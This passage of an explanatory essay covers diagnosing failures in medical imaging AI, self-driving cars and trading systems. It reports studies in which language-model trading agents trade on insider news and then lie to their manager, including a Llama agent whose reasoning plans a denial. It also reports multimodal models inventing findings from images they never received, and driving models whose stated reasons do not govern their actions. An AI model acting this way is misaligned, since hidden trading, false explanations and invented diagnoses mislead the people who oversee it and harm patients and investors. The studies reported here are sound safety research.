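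These were reconstructions of the published models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes DeGrave as saying that researchers generally released directions for making their models rather than the trained models themselves. His team made hundreds of variants to allow for possible differences. There is little sign that the originals harmed patients. The Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, reported in 2021 that several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research.

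Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detective" models that test for particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness. If a detective model can separate positive films from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

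### Multimodal models that answer without the image

The pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors each did one job. Newer multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, take in text and images and can answer questions about many kinds of scan. Their shortcuts are different because the question and answer choices can reveal a lot about the correct answer before the model uses the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six of these models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question included a short case description and at least one image. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. Scoring well without the images isn't necessarily a fault, since a good doctor could also answer many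 of these questions from the description.

The researchers therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so a model that had to guess should get about 20% right.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, all four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 17.1% |
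| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

Four of the models did much better than chance without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions (last column), this advantage disappeared, which suggests that the models had been using familiar combinations of options, perhaps from copies of the questions in their training data. With the image present, the same replacement made the questions easier, and GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%. GPT-4o has the lowest scores without images because it often refused to answer, which is the right response when a diagnostic tool has no image to examine.

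In another test, the researchers swapped the image in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence that models rely on learned links between images and answers, though they concede that the new images may have been harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images, because otherwise it would have kept giving the old answers and got very few of the altered questions right.

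Models can also describe images they have not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

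The invented findings were biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from scans, heart traces and skin photographs it hadn't been given, and it often diagnosed heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model that behaves this way may still diagnose cancer, and its answer will look just like one based on a real photograph.

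In the same study, researchers removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that is luck and some is legitimate use of the text. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the films removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray, although the result doesn't prove that the multimodal models ignored the films.

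Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues found that this can miss some, because GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when told to guess than when allowed to proceed as if the image were there. A safer check is to ask a model the same questions with and without the image and compare its answers.

The companies have since released newer models, which need the same tests. We can't assume that the next release will fix the problem, since Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions invented images more often than older ones. Gu and colleagues found real but modest gains between generations under their stricter tests.

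### Reading the internal features

Most of these findings came from changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. Researchers have also begun to look for the same faults inside the models. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to a question with and without its image, labels the answers that seem not to depend on the image, and tests whether a probe can predict that label from the model's internal activity. A reliable probe could warn a doctor that a particular answer may not depend on the image. But the labels are approximate, because nobody can tell directly from an answer whether the model used the image. A probe trained on them could reproduce their mistakes.

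One feature researchers identified in MAIRA-2, the X-ray reporting model described earlier, responds to chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, and Zech and colleagues warned that a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The feature doesn't show that MAIRA-2 makes this mistake, since a good report should mention the tube anyway. To find out, an auditor would have to suppress the feature and check whether the model stopped reporting collapsed lungs that were still visible on the X-ray.

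Other tools identify the part of an image that is enough to produce the model's answer. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from the British research group CHAI, describes using one such tool, ReX, on a model that detects brain tumours. On one scan, ReX found that the model relied on the tumour. On another, the model was also right, but it relied on the patient's eyeball. An accuracy score counts both answers as correct. Developers of brain-imaging models have encountered this problem often enough that some now digitally remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

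### Would external validation have been enough?

Much of this evidence supports the case for validation. External tests gave the first warning about both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 detectors, and a hospital that saw an AUC of 0.76 could have rejected the COVID-19 model without knowing about the markers. Reporting each hospital's results separately would have shown that the pneumonia score was inflated, even without outside data. Testing a model on a benchmark with the images removed also requires no access to its internal workings.

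But external validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, even at new hospitals. If more men than women test positive everywhere, a model can gain accuracy at every hospital by recognising men. The researchers therefore concluded that even some of the accuracy that remained in the external test might have nothing to do with signs of COVID-19 in the lungs. Chest tubes are a more dangerous example. They appear wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs, so a model that detects tubes could score well at every hospital while missing untreated patients. Testing the model separately on those patients would expose the fault, but only if the testers thought to do so.

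A poor score at a new hospital also does little to help a developer repair the model. The hospital may have sicker patients or label its films differently, and Zech and colleagues note that such differences can raise or lower a score. DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out other explanations before they could blame shortcuts, and they needed the maps and the edited films to identify those shortcuts. Inspection can also miss problems if it covers too few images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after someone has looked at many.

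The asthma rule is the hardest case for anyone who would rely on validation alone. Other hospitals that sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would probably have similar records, so testing the model on them would tend to confirm the rule. A forward-looking trial could have exposed the danger, but only by letting the model influence who went home, and asthmatic patients might have died before anyone noticed. The project had planned such a trial, and the neural networks were a strong candidate for it until someone read the rule.

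## What have driving failures shown about tracing a decision?

A driving system makes a long series of judgements, each affecting the next, whereas a diagnostic model usually makes one judgement about one patient. When a self-driving car hits somebody, investigators' chances of finding out which judgement went wrong depend largely on how the developers divided up the system's work.

### Two ways to build a driving system

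A modular system drives in four stages. Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist, with a parked van ahead of them both. The perception stage turns camera images and laser readings into a list of objects, including the cyclist, with the type, position and speed of each. The prediction stage estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and may give a high probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van. The planning stage chooses a path and speed that avoid those predicted movements, perhaps by dropping back until the cyclist has passed the van. The control stage converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

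Each stage passes its result to the next in a format that engineers defined, and the car can record these results. If the car hits the cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the list, whether the predicted path was right, whether the plan left enough room and whether the car followed the plan. The engineer may still not know why an entry on the list was wrong, because the perception stage usually contains trained networks that are themselves black boxes.

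An end-to-end driving model has no such list unless its developers add one. After a collision, the engineer has the recorded images and the planned path, but can't tell directly whether the model failed to detect the cyclist, wrongly predicted where the cyclist was going, or had the right information but didn't use it.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own modular driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did, and set out the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

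Two of Uber's design rules explain most of the failure. The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It also assigned a likely goal to some kinds of object, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
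|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

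The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. She was walking across the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software first registered an emergency.

The software then took no action for one second. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, during which the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that could prevent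 a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the discarded history did more damage than the pause. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 remained before impact. Even if the car had started braking at once, within those limits, it would still have been doing about 35 mph at impact, so it needed to recognise the danger earlier.

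The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, because an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing causes. Investigators could not have learned from the software's records why Uber had put one operator in the car instead of two, or why it seldom checked the video of its operators.

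### Could anyone have found the fault beforehand?

The investigators could explain the software's part in the crash because Uber gave them the car's record of each label and predicted path. They did not explain why the labels kept changing, which would have meant looking inside the classifier and wasn't necessary for the repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history whatever its label, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself on a case it already knew about, so the result is only weak evidence of how the software would perform in other crashes.

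Ordinary test driving had given no warning. Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, that distance without a death rules out only rates above about 536 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate. The test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

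A reviewer who read the design would have had a better chance of spotting the three faulty rules, because engineers wrote them and could have explained each one on request. Anyone who knew that the software discarded an object's history when it relabelled the object would have had reason to ask how often labels changed, and recordings from earlier trips could probably have shown this. The missing provision for people crossing mid-block was even easier to spot, because Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

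A well-chosen test would also have found the fault. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators, and it could have sent one across the road with a bicycle. Tempe still shows that inspection would have taken little effort and would have suggested which test to run.

### Cruise and the limits of a published explanation

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and she ended up in the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car also hit her and dragged her 20 feet, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She survived with serious injuries.

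Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first collision. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

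These findings would have been hard to reach without records from separate functions. They also point to a question a safety reviewer could have asked beforehand: what would the car do after a collision if it lost track of the person it had hit? Millions of miles of ordinary driving would hardly ever test that.

Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust, and being able to trace a system's decision doesn't help a regulator if the company withholds what it finds. Exponent's technical analysis came out heavily redacted, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report after reviewing about 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people. That report dealt mainly with what Cruise had told regulators and the media, and according to notes on it by the engineer Dan Luu, the safety of Cruise's cars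 was outside its scope. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise reports that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after.

### Waymo's recalls

Despite Waymo's safety record, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop signs were extended. Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless fleet means a software update, and had installed it on every car by November 2025. But Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents occurred after that. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents. Waymo may have misdiagnosed the fault, or diagnosed it correctly and failed to remove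 it. Either way, the company thought it had fixed the problem, and only further driving around real school buses showed that it hadn't.

Two recalls in 2026 show how a company can act before it has a full repair. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the cars could detect standing water and slow down but still fail to stop. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

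In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo had already taken its cars off the freeways while it worked on an update. This supports the argument for narrow permissions, since a company can keep cars away from floods or freeways without knowing which calculation failed. But someone has to notice the danger first, and in all these cases the danger became known when cars encountered it on public roads.

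### What end-to-end models lose and gain

If Uber's car had run on an end-to-end model, its records would have held the sensor readings and a series of planned paths. Investigators could have seen that the paths did not account for the woman until it was too late, but not the changing labels or the discarded history, because the model would have had no explicit labels.

But it would also have had no rule for discarding history. Advocates of end-to-end driving point to such blind spots in hand-built systems. Engineers decide what each stage passes on, so later stages never receive the facts the engineers leave out. A single trained model can in principle use anything in its input, including how a person has moved over the past few seconds. Given enough examples, it can learn without a written rule that people cross roads in the wrong places.

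A driving model can also learn shortcuts. In most recorded driving, a car's recent speed is a good predictor of how it will move over the next few seconds, because drivers usually keep doing what they were doing. A model that relies on recent speed will score well against the recordings but may drive into a stopped vehicle on the road.

### Models that give their reasons in words

Some developers have had models write explanations to try to recover what end-to-end models lose. In 2023 the British company Wayve announced LINGO-1, which commented on driving but didn't control the car. LINGO-2, announced in 2024, both comments and drives. The chip maker NVIDIA has released a family of two-part models called Alpamayo. The first part takes in the camera images and writes a single sentence, such as an instruction to nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. The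 second part uses the first part's output to generate a path. Engineers trained Alpamayo-R1 on examples and further trained its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Such a sentence looks like the record that helped the Tempe investigators, but it serves the same purpose only if the planned path depends on it. Researchers can test this by changing only the sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did so with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They recorded the path each model planned from its own explanation, then substituted an altered explanation and measured the average distance between the two paths. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

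Three of the models ran on the same 349 real driving events. The last column below covers only scenes where the model's unaltered explanation mentioned going left or right.

| Model | Shift when the stated decision changed | Shift when the text was deleted | Shift when the cameras were blank | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
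| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | Under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of the text, but changing the decision in the text moved its path only a fifth as far as losing the cameras did. AutoVLA responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. The researchers tested the fourth model, ORION, on other scenes and found that changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. This is not surprising, because ORION's planner works from an internal signal instead of the written words.

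The last column seems to contradict the others, since AutoVLA usually went the way it had stated even though altering the statement made little difference. The statement and the path probably matched because they have a common source. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and a model instructed to turn left can write "left" and steer left without using what it wrote. Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore poor evidence that one produced the other.

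Both Alpamayo models performed at about chance level on this measure, though it may understate their performance. It uses the side on which the path ends, and many of their explanations describe small nudges around an obstacle. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right may well end up on the right.

The researchers also erased objects from the images. When a model had given a parked truck as its reason, for example, they removed the truck and ran the model again. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, so they did depend on what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but no overall rate.

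*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with different information and found that removing the written reasoning hardly affected their planning scores, while removing data on the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes giving models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, including reasoning that called for emergency braking and for aggressive acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had either camera images or data on the car's recent motion.

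### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it anyway

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what controls Alpamayo-1.5's braking. One of the researchers, Marco Pavone, works at both NVIDIA and Stanford. The team built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

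The team first checked whether the model had detected the obstacle. They trained a simple decoder to tell from the model's internal activity whether an obstacle was present, and the decoder reached an AUC of 0.998. Yet at distances of 8 to 12 metres, the model planned a path into the obstacle in every scene they evaluated.

The researchers then removed the model's inputs one at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reason had the smallest effect of any change they tried. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also alters the image, so this test doesn't isolate the effect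 of the text, but it shows that the explanation can change greatly while the planned driving barely changes.

To test whether the model was able to plan a stop, the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and pushed it towards paths that stopped short, without changing any of the model's parameters. They used simulations rebuilt from recorded drives, in which the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The model hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes without this guidance and in none with it.

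Cercola and colleagues had therefore answered much the same questions that an engineer could answer from a modular system's log. The model had information about the obstacle and could plan a stop, but the information had too little influence on the plan. The study's main limitation is that every hazard was simulated, so the results don't measure how often a real car running this model would crash, and the team did not intend them to. The problem does not seem to be confined to this model. Senna, which chooses driving decisions in words, decided to slow or stop in 12% of cases with a hazard and 12% without one, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

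### Can decoding and replay replace a readable log?

This work partly supports a common defence of end-to-end models, that developers can decode intermediate outputs from them. But Uber's log recorded information that the system used, since its prediction stage worked from the label "bicycle" at Tempe. A decoder shows only that information is present somewhere in the model, not that the model used it to drive. Alpamayo-1.5 drove into obstacles that a decoder could detect almost perfectly.

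Decoders can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Cercola and colleagues used decoders, instead of the obstacle's exact position, to supply the guidance. At simulated sites that were new to the decoders, this cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% with the exact position. In a different simulator, the decoder could no longer distinguish scenes with a hazard from those without. Retraining helped, but the decoder was still better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, which is the distinction an investigator would need after a crash like those simulated.

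Developers can also replay a failure in simulation, whatever the system's design. They can remove the pedestrian, change the car's speed or install new software, and see whether the outcome changes. Replay tests possible causes directly, which a log doesn't. However, somebody has to propose the cause first, and the simulation has to be realistic enough for the model to respond as it would on the road.

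The same method can work before release. Recorded driving rarely shows a car heading for a stationary obstacle and needing to brake, because human drivers avoid such situations. A model can therefore score well on recordings and still have the fault that Cercola and colleagues found. Testing it on matched scenes with and without an obstacle would reveal the fault, whether or not the model is readable.

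## Does trading need understanding, or are hard limits enough?

If hard limits can replace understanding anywhere, they should be able to in trading. A firm that buys the wrong shares can sell them again, usually at a loss, whereas nobody can reverse a collision or a missed cancer. The firm can also see its holdings and losses second by second, and before the market opens it can set limits on both that work whether or not anybody knows why the algorithm is buying.

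But traders, unlike cyclists around a driverless car, study their rivals to profit from their mistakes, and a strategy may stop working once others have adapted to it. A fault at one firm can also spread, because large orders move prices, other firms' programs react to the new prices, and people who have never dealt with that firm may lose money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. No AI was involved, and programmers had written all the software by hand.

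The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight stopped using one of SMARS's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the child orders filled the parent. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent was filled.

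In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while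 the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong price.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Engineers later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

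The Knight case shows that people can fail to understand a program even when every line is readable. Nobody had connected the missed server, the reused flag and the missing counter, so the attempted repair made things worse. A second technician or a retest in 2005 could have revealed the danger, and neither would have required new science. The case is not evidence about black-box models, since anyone at Knight with access to the code could have read it.

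A hard limit would have worked without any of that knowledge. Knight's unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to SMARS, the program that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if they grew steadily, a connected limit would have stopped SMARS in about a second. Instead, Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not show the limits, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

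### How ordinary programs produced the crash of 2010

Knight's program malfunctioned, but in the crash of 6 May 2010 the programs seem to have done roughly what their designers intended. Together they produced a collapse that nobody had planned. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

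That afternoon, investors were already nervous about European government debt. One investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program fed in orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

A rule like this is supposed to keep a large seller from overwhelming the buyers, but it treats high volume as a sign of many buyers. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts to high-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. If these traders pass the 900 contracts among themselves five times, they add 4,500 to the volume. The program then sells about 400 more in the next minute, even though nobody has bought any to hold.

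Something like this happened on a much larger scale in the flash crash of May 2010. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that a trading program increased its selling as volume rose. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price of E-mini futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to a passage from the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

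Then trading in the E-mini paused for five seconds. When it resumed, buyers stepped in and the price began to rise, although the original program was still selling.

A program that made up about 9% of trading can't account for the collapse alone. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was no single culprit. Anyone who read the sell program's instructions could have seen that it ignored price, and might have objected. But its effect depended on how other firms' programs would respond, and the seller had no access to those programs. Each firm could have understood its own program perfectly without foreseeing the crash.

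### How learning traders came to collude

People had written the rules that these programs followed, but a program that uses reinforcement learning finds its own strategy by trial and error. Several such programs may arrive at a strategy that benefits them all and harms everyone else. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in a simulated market.

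In the main experiments, two programs knew the true value of an asset and traded it alongside three other parties. One placed random orders, another bought when the price was low and sold when it was high, and a market maker set the price after seeing the total of the programs' and the random trader's orders. Each period used a new asset.

A simplified example, which follows the model's formulas but leaves out the random orders, shows why both programs would earn more by ordering less. Suppose the asset is worth 24 cents more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares the two programs order raise the price by 1 cent. If they compete, each orders 8,000 shares. The price rises by 16 cents, which leaves a margin of 8 cents a share, and each program earns $640. If each orders only 6,000, the price rises by 12 cents and each earns $720. But either program could then raise its own profit to $810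 by ordering 9,000 while the other stayed at 6,000, which would cut the other's profit to $540.

Human traders might agree to stay at 6,000 and threaten to punish cheating. The programs couldn't communicate, and neither had been given any information about its opponent. Each kept a table of estimated values for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. Usually the program chose the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picked one at random, and it did so less often as time went on. After each period, it updated one entry:

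new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, set at 0.01, controls how fast new experience replaces old, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future rewards. An order could therefore have a high estimate because it led to a profitable situation, even if its immediate profit was modest.

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and found that the programs learned to collude in two ways, depending on the market.

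When random trading was low and there were plenty of price-sensitive investors, the last price was a good guide to how much the programs had ordered. At first, while both programs were choosing mostly at random, large orders earned the most and received high estimates. As random choices became rarer, both programs placed large orders against each other, profits fell, and so did the estimates for large orders. Eventually small orders had the higher estimates after a moderate price movement. Small orders caused another moderate movement, so the programs kept returning to the same profitable situation. After a sharp price movement, large orders still had the higher estimates, and both programs placed them.

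This works like a threat to punish cheating, though nobody programmed one. To check, the researchers forced one program to order more for a single period, and it earned extra money at the other's expense. In the next period both programs ordered aggressively and earned less than usual, and afterwards they held back again. When the researchers removed the last price from the table, the extra profit disappeared. With the price included, the programs' profits had been about three-quarters of the way from competitive levels to those of a perfect cartel, and about 10% higher than they would have been under competition. In the simplified example, that would be $700 each.

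When random trading was heavy, the price no longer showed what the other program had done, but the programs still colluded because of a fault in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large order during a surge of random buying. The price shoots up, the program loses heavily and its estimate of that order's value falls sharply. It then avoids the order, so the estimate is never corrected. If random selling gives the same order a huge profit instead, the program uses it again and soon corrects the estimate. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high. This affects large orders most because random trading changes their profits most, so both programs settle on small orders, which benefits both. When the researchers forced one program to cheat in this market, the other did not respond.

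In both kinds of market, stronger collusion made trading more expensive for others and made prices reflect the asset's value less accurately. But the two causes call for different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting the programs' memory or complexity might prevent the first kind of collusion but make the second worse. A regulator who saw only the unusually high profits could easily choose the wrong remedy.

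Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling these results collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the programs had made none. That is a fair objection to the word, but other investors lose money whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement is also why existing competition law, which looks for communication or shared intent, may hardly apply to such programs.

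Realism is a bigger problem. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, in a market whose basic conditions never changed. At one period a second, day and night, that is about eight months to 1,600 years. Firms can train programs much faster in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues point out, but competing firms would not normally train their programs against each other. The study is also a working paper, though Dou and colleagues list it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*. It shows that learning programs can collude without being told to, but not that they do so in any real market.

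### A language model that hid its reasons

This kind of collusion leaves no message for an investigator to find. The investigator can ask a trader built on a language model why it made a trade, but its answer may be false.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio and gave it a non-public tip about a company. The model traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024), a survey of the field, cites the experiment as a reason to investigate this behaviour before firms use these models in practice.

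GPT-4 is now an old model, but later models have shown the same behaviour. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models, all with public parameters. The models received a public recommendation to hold a stock and private news that the company was about to merge. The researchers varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless, the pressure on the firm and the chance of being caught, and ran each combination 100 times. They tested single agents and teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade and the last made the decision and reported it.

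Single agents traded on the private news in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. Single agents kept up the deception after a direct follow-up question from the manager in 31.0% of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. So among runs where the trade was made, single agents kept up the false account about 88% of the time and teams about 91%. Teamwork mainly made the trade more likely, and made little difference to how often agents that had traded kept lying about it.

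These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading systems, so the rates may not apply to a model a bank would choose now. The researchers also used another language model to judge most of the results.

Researchers disagree about what such experiments reveal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will make an insider trade, and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time, its output looks like a plan to deceive, although nothing in the machine favours deception. He argues that the 2023 experiment had a similar weakness. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and the researchers recorded what the model wrote without measuring how strongly it favoured a false answer over a true one. He suggests checking whether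 a model favours falsehoods that protect a gain over falsehoods that bring it nothing.

For a compliance officer, the trade is illegal whichever account is right, and the model's explanation is useless as evidence. In one example from Onyame and colleagues, a Llama model's private reasoning included a plan to deny knowing about the merger. The model then told the manager that its algorithms had identified the opportunity from market trends. Anyone reading the private reasoning would have caught this lie, but a model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its decision.

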